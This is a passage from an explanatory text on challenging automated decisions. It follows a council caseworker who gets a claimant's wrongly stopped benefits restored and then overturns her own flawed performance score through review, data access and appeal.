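The letter tells them both that a tool stopped the payments and lists the facts the tool used, including a monthly income of £2,300 from two employers. Priya knows he has one job, and his payslips show £1,150 a month. His employer changed its name in January, and the payroll records now contain the same wages under both names.

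Priya files a challenge with Mr Adeyemi's payslips attached and notes that his rent is due on Friday. A duty manager restores the payments that afternoon while the review goes ahead. A reviewer who hasn't worked on the claim compares the payslips with the payroll records, corrects the income and runs the tool again, and the score falls to 22. Priya and Mr Adeyemi receive a written explanation of the mistake within ten working days. If the reviewer had replied only that payroll data are official, either of them could have appealed to someone outside the reviewer's team, who would have had to address the payslips.

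The council then searches for other claimants whose wages were recorded under two names for the same employer. It finds 31, nine of whom had lost payments, and pays those nine what they are owed. Priya's manager leaves the two hours she spent on the challenge out of her monthly target, so that helping one client doesn't count against her.

Leaving out any one step could have undone this. If the letter had mentioned only "income", Mr Adeyemi would have replied that his income hadn't changed, and Priya might never have found the second employer. Without the suspension, he would have missed the rent before winning his challenge, and the law's one-month time limit wouldn't have prevented that. If the council had corrected only his file, the next payroll update could have doubled his wages again, and the nine others would still have been missing their money.

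### An employee challenges her own score

A few months later, Priya receives a score herself. The council compares the number of cases each caseworker closes in a quarter with an expected number, which a tool calculates from their colleagues' closures. Priya closed 41 cases and her expected number was 50, so she was 18% below it. Anyone more than 15% below gets a formal warning.

The council told staff about the tool before introducing it, so Priya kept a record of her work. She was on leave for 12 of the quarter's 60 working days, and her score sheet shows no adjustment for that. By her calculation, her expected caseload should have been 50 × 48 ÷ 60 = 40 cases, which she slightly exceeded. She challenges the score, and the council postpones the warning.

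The reviewer comes from another department, because Priya's manager set the 15% limit and might want to defend it. The reviewer answers within two weeks but rejects the challenge. He writes that everybody takes some leave, so the tool's expected figure already allows for it.

That sounds convincing, and Priya can't refute it from her own records. Like the teachers in Houston, she needs data about other people. She appeals, and the council gives her union representative an anonymised table of her colleagues' working days and closed cases. They had worked 57 days on average, so the tool had allowed for three days of leave, not 12. The correct expected figure for Priya is 50 × 48 ÷ 57, or about 42 cases, and she was less than 3% below it. She and the reviewer had each been partly right, and the appeal panel withdraws the warning.

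The council changes the tool to count the days each person worked and recalculates the quarter. Other people who had been away a long time also move up. Some of them had been ill or caring for a relative, and the old method may have treated them unlawfully. A few colleagues move down, but the council had decided beforehand that nobody would be worse off for that quarter because of a correction. Without that rule, Priya's colleagues would have had reason to resent her challenge, and the council would have had reason to refuse to recalculate, as Houston's district did.

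Priya had less legal protection than Mr Adeyemi. His payments stopped automatically, so Article 22C gave him a right to human review. If a manager considers the circumstances before issuing Priya's warning, the article does not cover that decision, and she depends largely on the council's own procedure and general employment law.

In her case, access to her colleagues' figures was the step most likely to be missing. Without the table of those figures, the dispute would have ended with the reviewer's plausible answer and a warning on her file. Protection from reprisal also mattered more this time because her manager still allocates her cases. For the next six months, the council's personnel department compares her workload with her colleagues' and asks the manager to explain if she suddenly gets all the hardest families.
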